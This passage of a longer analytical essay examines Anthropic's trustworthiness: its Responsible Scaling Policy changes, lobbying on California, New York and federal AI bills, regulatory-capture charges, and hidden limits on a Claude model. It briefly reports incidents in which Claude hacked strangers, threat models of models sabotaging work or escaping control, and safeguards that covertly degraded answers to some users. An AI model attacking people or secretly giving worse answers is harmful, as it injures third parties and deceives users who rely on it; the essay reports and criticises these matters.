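Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

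| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic thinks every developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Small groups are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new kinds of these weapons | Apply those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model |
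| Sabotage important work from within | Report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk | Models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up research | Keep records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and research better security | States, malicious employees and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

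Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for reducing the risks of basic weapons and sabotage. It says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing the risk from automated research, which its critics fear most.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

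Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic's leaders often describe, in which a less careful rival is close behind. In November 2026 OpenAI's best public model roughly matched Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a secure lead. One careless company at the frontier is enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which it had always been free to do.

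The new policy does require Anthropic to disclose more. Every three to six months the company must publish a Risk Report on its models, including the more dangerous ones it uses only internally. If it decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar dangers, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must then approve the report.

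Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them: it had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changing the way it keeps customers' data could improve its safeguards. The report is some evidence that safety was a real reason for the 30-day data rule that Ben Thompson criticised in June, since Anthropic had been studying data retention for months.

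Anthropic has already loosened one of the new rules. Version 3.0 gave all staff with ordinary clearance the unredacted Risk Reports, partly so that they could object if the public version left out too much. Since July, Anthropic has been required to show the full text to only 200 employees. The rest get a version with as few cuts as possible. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

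### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a company cannot make AI safe by stopping on its own. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Dario Amodei gave a similar answer in October, saying that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

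Anthropic has been fairly consistent about this since. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June 2026 the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, after reading the company's share-offering documents, that Anthropic would not act alone on Amodei's plan for pacing AI, except by admitting outside evaluators.

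Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. He thinks promising to pause even if other companies didn't was never a good idea. ASL-4 would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from government-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in the two years or so that might remain without pausing development for a long time or cutting back so far that the effect would be similar. In his experience, ASL-3 motivated staff because it was difficult but achievable, whereas ASL-4 seemed so daunting and abstract that it gave them little direction.

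Karnofsky also worried that the promise could distort Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they gave in, but the results were often unclear enough to leave room for bias. Nine months after Anthropic applied ASL-3, a large trial and other research had still not shown whether the biological risk was high. He thinks that if Anthropic had paused over evidence like that, governments would probably have seen it as a false alarm.

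This is a good reason to avoid rules that punish honest reporting, but a weaker reason to give the company more discretion. If money can bias staff when they decide whether a model is dangerous, it can also bias executives when they decide whether the danger justifies a pause.

### What the policy was originally for

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was not a main goal in 2023. He and his collaborators wanted to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and help people agree about the risks. Their proposal also allowed a company to continue if its rivals were racing ahead, but the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2026 account of its original aims is similar and does not mention a voluntary pause.

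However, Anthropic's own words encouraged people to expect a commitment. It wrote in its October 2024 changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression this gave. The commitment was also part of how the policy was supposed to work. Anthropic hoped to make safeguards "requirements for launching (and training) new models", and a requirement motivates people less if they know the company will drop it when it becomes too hard to meet.

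Anthropic could have kept the old promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky considered this and decided against it, because staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans and he doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone. But using the clause would have required Anthropic to say publicly that its work was unsafe when it chose to carry on. The new Risk Reports preserve part of that requirement, since Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

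The critics are right that Anthropic went back on a promise, although it did so openly and gave reasons. Those reasons may justify the change, but they also mean that nobody should rely on Anthropic to keep a promise that would make it fall behind. Karnofsky himself does not expect any frontier company to pause for long because of a policy like this.

### The frontier compliance framework

Anthropic has a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, because of SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* pointed out that most frontier companies already had such frameworks, so the main difference was that the state could now enforce them. Anthropic published its new framework in December 2025, and was the first major AI company to publish a framework for complying with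 the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework explains how Anthropic evaluates dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and how it would respond to an incident.

Anthropic said at the time that under California's law, companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, it publicly dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's board can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained that promise, whenever it likes, but California can act if Anthropic breaks its separate compliance framework.

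Nathan Calvin complained that this framework is weaker and does not bind Anthropic's internal use of its models. If he is right, the state cannot use it to enforce Anthropic's promises about the AI research its critics fear most. One reasonable argument for keeping the documents separate is that a company would set easier safety goals if it could be fined for missing any of them. But Anthropic could have put its most important promises about internal models in the framework and left the rest out.

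### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

The new policy faced its first big test in November 2026, when Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. A company can meet this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. It can also do so if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which under version 3.4 means that three things are true:

1. Anthropic observes or expects that AI capabilities will improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over a long period without such help.
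2. Automated research could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of it, which makes training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Two such years would make training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, so a company would have to achieve roughly an 81-fold gain in one year.

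On 10 November, Anthropic said in an updated filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall pace, not on what it had seen in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision.

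A day before the filing, Anthropic had published a report saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing because the decision was about future models. But Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it stopped METR from publishing evidence that included Anthropic's forecasts. Outsiders therefore cannot check the decision properly. METR thinks the company may plausibly have crossed the threshold by July.

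Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down unless one of its two promises about competitors applies. The company is supposed to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, and to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, an independent reviewer must see the full version and publish comments.

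Under the old policy, the consequences could have been far greater. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it declared that a model had crossed the highest research threshold. The definitions have changed since then, so the old rule might not have applied in November. But within nine months of dropping the promise, Anthropic was close enough to the danger it addressed that the company publicly said it expected to get there.

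The announcement also supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, without waiting for a model that clearly crossed it. It might have been much more reluctant to do so if the declaration had required it to stop work. But it may also have made the declaration because a company selling shares has a legal duty to tell investors about important risks.

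### The alleged promise not to push the frontier

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking an earlier, unpublished promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood from Amodei that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described getting a similar impression from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but would not publicly release one until a competitor had released something as good.

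Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, reported in November 2025 that another early investor, Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. Samin also reported that Anthropic's leaders gave this assurance to people considering jobs there.

The written evidence is weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, and that it had released Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed. This fits the policy Gwern described, but Anthropic did not promise to continue that policy. According to someone who asked several employees about the assurance, they said it had never been an explicit commitment, although it might have described the company's priorities at the time.

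In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier. If Gwern's account is accurate, releasing the model was inconsistent with what Amodei had said, though building it was not.

The accounts are similar enough that Amodei probably did say something that sounded like a promise, but they do not show that he meant to deceive anyone. He may have described a plan that he later changed, or his listeners may have heard a firmer commitment than he intended. Even so, when several people misunderstand a company in the same way, and some of them are giving it money, the company should correct them. If Anthropic had changed its mind, it could have said so when it released Claude 3 Opus.

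### Samin's case and the objections to it

Samin cited the frontier assurance in a much longer argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy. He also accused the company of lobbying against strong regulation and doubted that its board and trustees would restrain it. He urged staff to consider leaving capabilities work or to press for stronger oversight.

His clearest evidence is that Anthropic offered some departing employees severance agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to. OpenAI dropped similar terms after they became public in May 2024. Anthropic did not address its own until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, publicly disclosed them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now forbids agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. The severance terms were a serious failing for a company that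 relies on its staff to notice danger, and Anthropic fixed them only under pressure.

Samin also argued that Anthropic had quietly weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy before version 3. The texts partly support him. He says that Anthropic removed a commitment to plan for pauses, and the changelog has no entry about that. But Anthropic did disclose the change about insiders, and it recorded in the changelog that it would no longer define tests a level ahead.

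Samin also asked what would convince Anthropic that AI is too dangerous to continue, and found no clear answer. In 2023 the company promised to assume that the safety problem might be extremely hard until it had good evidence to the contrary, and to sound the alarm if necessary. In July 2025, Samin notes, Amodei said he saw no evidence that people would be unable to control the technology. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which is consistent with Samin's criticism, but in September Amodei did sound an alarm and asked the whole industry to slow down.

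One commenter thought the post was designed more to lower trust in Anthropic than to find out what had happened. The commenter wrote that company leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and that Samin had not distinguished such changes from deception. The commenter also found it hard to tell which claims Samin could prove and which he had inferred. For example, the commenter asked whether he had figures on staff and computing power to support his claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercial products as OpenAI, or whether the claim just seemed plausible to him.

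Samin asked people to point out specific errors and offered to correct them. Another reader objected that Samin's motives and style were irrelevant, because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them. Samin had labelled one of his claims about lobbying speculative because he could not confirm it with several independent sources.

The commenter is right that "untrustworthy" is too vague to test, and some of Samin's evidence is weak. For example, he writes that unnamed people familiar with the leaders' thinking told him the policy's exact wording doesn't affect the leaders' decisions. But Karnofsky's account of how the policy changed work across the company suggests that it mattered a good deal, at least for ASL-3. Readers can still check the severance agreements and the changes to the policy without trusting Samin. Those facts justify the narrower conclusion that people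 should not rely on a promise from Anthropic unless someone else can enforce it.

### How other companies compare

The commenter also asked whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other AI labs or companies in general. The best-known comparison of AI labs is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, had made eight promises to the US government, including promises to test models before release and protect their weights. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed scoring guide and gave each company a percentage based on what it had publicly disclosed.

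OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored especially low on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. These scores partly measure openness, because a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would get no credit. Some companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, but a public promise is worth little if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

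The study also cannot show which companies would keep a promise that seriously hurt their business. A company can publish test results or hire security staff without losing its place at the frontier, but it might lose that place if it paused. A high score for the easier promises is therefore only weak evidence that a company would pause.

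## Whether safety labs shape rules and norms to their own advantage

Anthropic and its critics agree that voluntary promises are not enough to make AI safe, and Anthropic says it wants laws that bind its rivals as well as itself. Many AI safety advocates think Anthropic weakens the regulation it claims to want. Some investors, open-source developers and Trump administration officials instead think it wants strict regulation to shut out competitors, which would be regulatory capture.

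If the safety advocates are right, we would expect Anthropic to ask legislators for narrower duties, smaller fines and weaker enforcement than the legislators had proposed. We would also expect it to favour *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, even when the federal law is mild. If the other group is right, we would expect Anthropic to support rules that burden small companies and developers of open models more than Anthropic, and to oppose exemptions for them. Anthropic says it seeks the strictest law that can pass. If so, we would expect it to accept a weak bill only when a stronger one has no chance.

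A single request is rarely enough to distinguish these explanations, because a sincere company may also ask legislators to fix a badly written clause. Anthropic's record across several bills is more informative.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. That July, Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. Wiener accepted several of them in August.

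| What Anthropic asked for | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Before any harm occurs, the state can act only in a few cases, such as a missing safety plan, false statements about the plan or an imminent catastrophe | The attorney general can seek fines only after harm or over an imminent threat, but can still ask a court to stop other violations |
| No new Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | No division, but a nine-member board inside an existing agency |
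| The quality of a developer's safety plan counts when a court decides whether it took reasonable care | Included |
| No duty on cloud companies to check customers who buy huge amounts of computing power | The duty stays |

On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

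Most of these requests would have weakened the bill. The limit on early enforcement matters most, because fining a company after a catastrophe does little good if the catastrophe is as bad as Anthropic fears. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state should hold companies responsible for results rather than prescribe methods.

Amodei gave a political explanation in a reply on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He had concluded early on that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and all of them hated the bill. Anthropic had about 500 employees and did not count itself as large. He spent weeks on the text, drafted several alternative versions and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its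 opposition and thinks he almost succeeded, but the other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He also said an investor had made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

The veto supports Amodei's reading of the politics, since even the weaker bill failed. It doesn't show that the concessions were wise, because the companies they were meant to win over weren't persuaded. Still, if Anthropic had simply wanted no regulation, it could have joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill. The charge of regulatory capture fits this episode worst, because SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which left out small companies, and Anthropic asked for less enforcement.

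### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar but narrower bill, in June 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work, publicly objected that the bill's key definitions were too vague for companies to know how to comply, and that the state might punish a company without giving it a chance to correct a fault in its safety plan. He also thought the bill defined a "safety incident" so broadly, and set such a short deadline for reporting one (72 hours), that companies would file many trivial reports. He warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

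Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, called parts of this misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on computing power for the final training of a frontier model. Courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations. Financial companies in New York already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the bill required only a short initial report. Bores also thought a right to correct violations before enforcement would make the law nearly toothless.

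Bores was right about smaller companies, because a firm that can spend $100 million on one training run is not small in the ordinary sense. His point about corrections is also strong. If a company can fix each violation after the state finds it, it has little reason to comply beforehand. Clark's complaint about vague definitions was more reasonable, since an agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss an important one.

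Of the three state bills, New York's RAISE Act best supports the charge that Anthropic weakens regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wanted state laws to cover only transparency, and ideally wanted a single national rule. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with smaller fines that kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and Anthropic then welcomed it.

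### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with Anthropic's public support. Critics have called it watered down. Amodei replied in December 2026 that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which became one of the bill's sources. According to 凤凰网's translation, he said the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would stay neutral.

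The bill did get weaker. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excluded some safety incidents that had not caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised the late changes to the whistleblower rules. Another amendment removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers used only internally. Developers instead had to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. Anthropic benefits from that change, whoever asked for it, and many of the company's critics fear internal use most.

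Amodei did not include the stronger draft in his reply. If it were published, anyone could check his claim by comparing the draft with the final law. Anthropic's public endorsement gives his claim some support, because it said regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes. Anthropic called the bill a "solid path", not a complete answer.

By supporting SB 53, Anthropic also helped turn its own practice into law. It had already been publishing a safety framework for two years, so it gave up little by doing so. This need not imply bad motives, since the people who designed such frameworks hoped governments would eventually require them.

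Amodei also said that passing SB 53 allowed Anthropic to push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that a frontier AI bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the Trump administration called it "unfixable" in a letter. If Anthropic backed that bill, its position annoyed an administration with a great deal of power over its business.

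The best evidence against the charge that Anthropic weakens regulation is its opposition in 2025 to a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. The ban would have freed Anthropic from state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Amodei objected to it for that reason, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

### The leaked federal bill

The same objection came up again in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft was real and said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

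Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each frontier developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". In October Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that sets standards for evaluators. He thought Anthropic's draft was much weaker overall, though better on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI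 research.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a dangerous model by itself. It would have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, meaning it would not have to give their expertise any special weight. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

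Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would do $200 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, and blocking the model would cost its developer and users $2 billion. A judge who weighed both figures would block it. The draft would have required the judge to consider the $2 billion but not the $10 billion, and the judge might also decide that a 5% chance was not "imminent".

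Anthony Cimino, replying for Anthropic, said that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the procedure with the way courts handle urgent dangers at work or from chemicals, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz disputed the workplace comparison, saying that a court can issue a temporary order against an imminent danger before the employer has received notice. He thinks frontier AI needs a process at least that fast, because some mistakes could be permanent.

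Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary power, since the government had forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. In December, Amodei added that agencies with unlimited power to block models may become lax because they never have to explain themselves, while agencies that must justify their decisions in court are often stricter. This is a good argument for making the department give reasons, but not for having a court ignore the department's expertise or for listing only the downsides of blocking in the draft.

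Anthropic's draft would have preempted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not child safety laws. Hashim reports that it also would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act did not do. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. Only Congress could have tightened the rules later, even though Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive within a year.

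Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. By Anthropic's own test, the draft should not have offered an override this broad. In July, Bullock had already criticised another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, which offered more than Anthropic's draft in return for overriding state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but argued that its override made it harmful on balance.

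The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Cimino pointed out that the threshold came from California law and said it was probably time to reconsider it.

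The numbers do match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define the serious risks that companies must plan for and report on. It also refers to a "material" risk, not an imminent one. The draft used the numbers as a minimum that the government had to prove before it could act. Mowshowitz also thinks recent events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have strengthened the case for a lower threshold. An incident like that can be a serious warning even if nobody dies and the damage is well below $1 billion.

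Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported Anthropic's promise on 20 October to rewrite the bill. Amodei later took responsibility for two mistakes: the document looked like a complete bill, and it overrode too much state law. He said his staff had only turned the company's published proposals into legal language because some congressional offices had asked, and that he had never read the text.

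That makes deliberate deception less likely, but it is not reassuring. Amodei says he spent weeks on a California bill in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller. He should have read this text at least once before it reached Congress, since it could have overridden the laws of three states. He also describes it as a fragment, but the spokesperson gave no such warning when first recommending the policies.

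### The letter about misconfiguration

Anthropic also told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a misconfiguration. Amodei backed away from that description after Calvin criticised it.

The wording matters because it affects what lawmakers think they need to fix. If the cause is a badly configured system, better engineering may be enough. If a model attacks people whenever the configuration allows it, the model is dangerous too, and a law should probably cover how companies train and test it. Both explanations can be true of the same incident. Anthropic emphasised to lawmakers the one that called for less regulation, although its own research is largely about models that misbehave.

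### The charge of regulatory capture

The opposite charge predates the leaked bill. In August 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", which it said would make AI less safe and less democratic. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei rejected as an "outrageous lie" the claim that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely. In a later draft executive order, the Trump administration blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

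Nvidia has a stake in this debate, since it profits when more companies train models and Anthropic supports export controls that reduce Nvidia's sales. But its argument doesn't depend on its motives. Some of the costs of complying with a law, such as lawyers and testing staff, are fixed, so they take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of that. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend about 0.015%.

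Amodei's main answer is that Anthropic asks for exemptions to protect start-ups. SB 53 puts its main burdens on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that limit. A company that wanted to drive out start-ups would not have proposed it. However, the exemption does not cover a challenger that has just outgrown it, such as the company in the example, which is a more serious competitor than a start-up.

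The argument about open models came to a head in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. When Anthropic refused to sign Nvidia's open letter, David Sacks, an investor and White House AI adviser, accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered that he had never advocated banning open models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban on Chinese ones would shield Anthropic from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Instead he wanted three things:

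- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to authoritarian governments;
- action against companies that train their models on huge numbers of answers from better ones;
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Each of these would help Anthropic commercially if it slowed cheaper rivals. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but open developers would find them harder to pass because of a real difference in risk. Anthropic can block dangerous requests on its own servers and correct a mistake the next day. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

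Sacks and his allies returned to the subject in August. The investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as proof that Anthropic wanted itself and the US government to decide who could use powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks noticed Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is very weak evidence because he heard the remark secondhand, from people he did not name.

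More substantially, Sacks compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He thinks American models would have to wait for approval while China's would not, and that only Anthropic could easily comply with strict rules. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize".

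Amodei replied that regulation can protect big companies or restrain them, depending on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running it takes so much computing power. He thought open models only partly solve this, since their users need computing power too. Kahn largely sided with him, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that big chains probably find easier to follow.

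Restaurants show that regulation and competition can coexist, but the comparison makes Amodei's case look slightly stronger than it is. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and few industries with thousands of competitors have rules that one competitor helped to write. A weakness in Sacks's argument is that his worry about centralised power also applies to an unregulated AI industry, since a few companies already own most of the computing power.

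### The restriction on building rival models

Anthropic can also shape its market without any law, through the rules it sets for its own products. The clearest example is the restriction it placed on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model on 9 June, originally described safeguards that made Claude less effective at "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models or designing AI chips. According to the passage that caused the outcry, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would work by methods such as changing the user's request or using *steering vectors*, which alter a model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction.

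Anthropic's safety reason for this was that it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) shows that Anthropic also gave a commercial reason, which was that the safeguards would help enforce its existing ban on using Claude to build competing models.

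Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over the limits. Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and stopped hiding the limits but kept them in place.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, argued that the policy was anticompetitive. Amodei says he read Ball as one of the thoughtful sceptics while working on SB 1047, so he could not easily dismiss him as a partisan. Ball's description fits, because the policy made a product worse specifically for customers who might compete with Anthropic, while Anthropic kept using its models to speed up its own research. If the danger is that AI accelerates AI development, it makes little sense to exempt a company with one of the fastest-improving models.

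Mowshowitz disagrees about the restriction itself. He thinks Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from using its best models to build frontier systems, even if the motive is partly competitive. In his view, its serious mistake was hiding what it was doing. Companies are usually free to refuse to help a rival, but secretly giving a paying customer worse answers is different, because the customer may rely on those answers and won't know to look elsewhere.

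There is also a safety argument for the restriction, since in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer with a bigger lead has more room to be careful. But this only holds if Anthropic uses its extra lead that way. The restriction also depended on what customers asked for, regardless of how careful they were. If Anthropic mainly feared developers with weak safeguards, it could have offered full access to developers that let outsiders inspect their safeguards. That would have reduced the risk it described and given its rivals a reason to become safer.

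### Whether both charges can be true

The charges that Anthropic wants weak regulation and that it wants rules that hold back its rivals can both be true, although regulation can't be both toothless and so strict that nobody else can comply. An established company gains most from rules that require what it already does, cost its challengers more and prevent anyone from adding stricter ones. The leaked draft came close to this. It combined evaluations that Anthropic was already inviting with a weak power to block models and a broad override of state law.

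Some of the record does not fit this combination. Anthropic proposed an exemption that helps start-ups, and it fought a ban on state laws even though the ban would have saved it money. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trusts its own judgement about AI and distrusts anyone with the power to overrule it. That would explain why it supported SB 53, which turned its existing practice into law, and why it tried to limit the powers of the attorney general in SB 1047 and the Commerce Department in the leaked draft. It would also explain why Anthropic thought it could decide, in secret, who should get help to build frontier models. Ben Thompson's argument about sincerity applies here, since people who believe they are the most responsible developer will easily believe that a rule in their favour is good for safety.

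Anthropic could support a law that requires no more than it already does out of either conviction or self-interest, so its response to bills that require more is better evidence of its motives. Such a bill should come soon. In his December reply, Amodei promised that Anthropic would support laws requiring tests, audits, internal risk assessments, and evaluators with access like an employee's. He also promised to support waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement and a way to hold back unsafe models, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. Waiting periods would especially burden Anthropic because they would slow the research that has put it at the frontier. If it backs a bill that contains them and doesn't ask for them to be softened, the safety advocates will have been wrong about it in the case that matters most to them.

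## Who can overrule Anthropic's management

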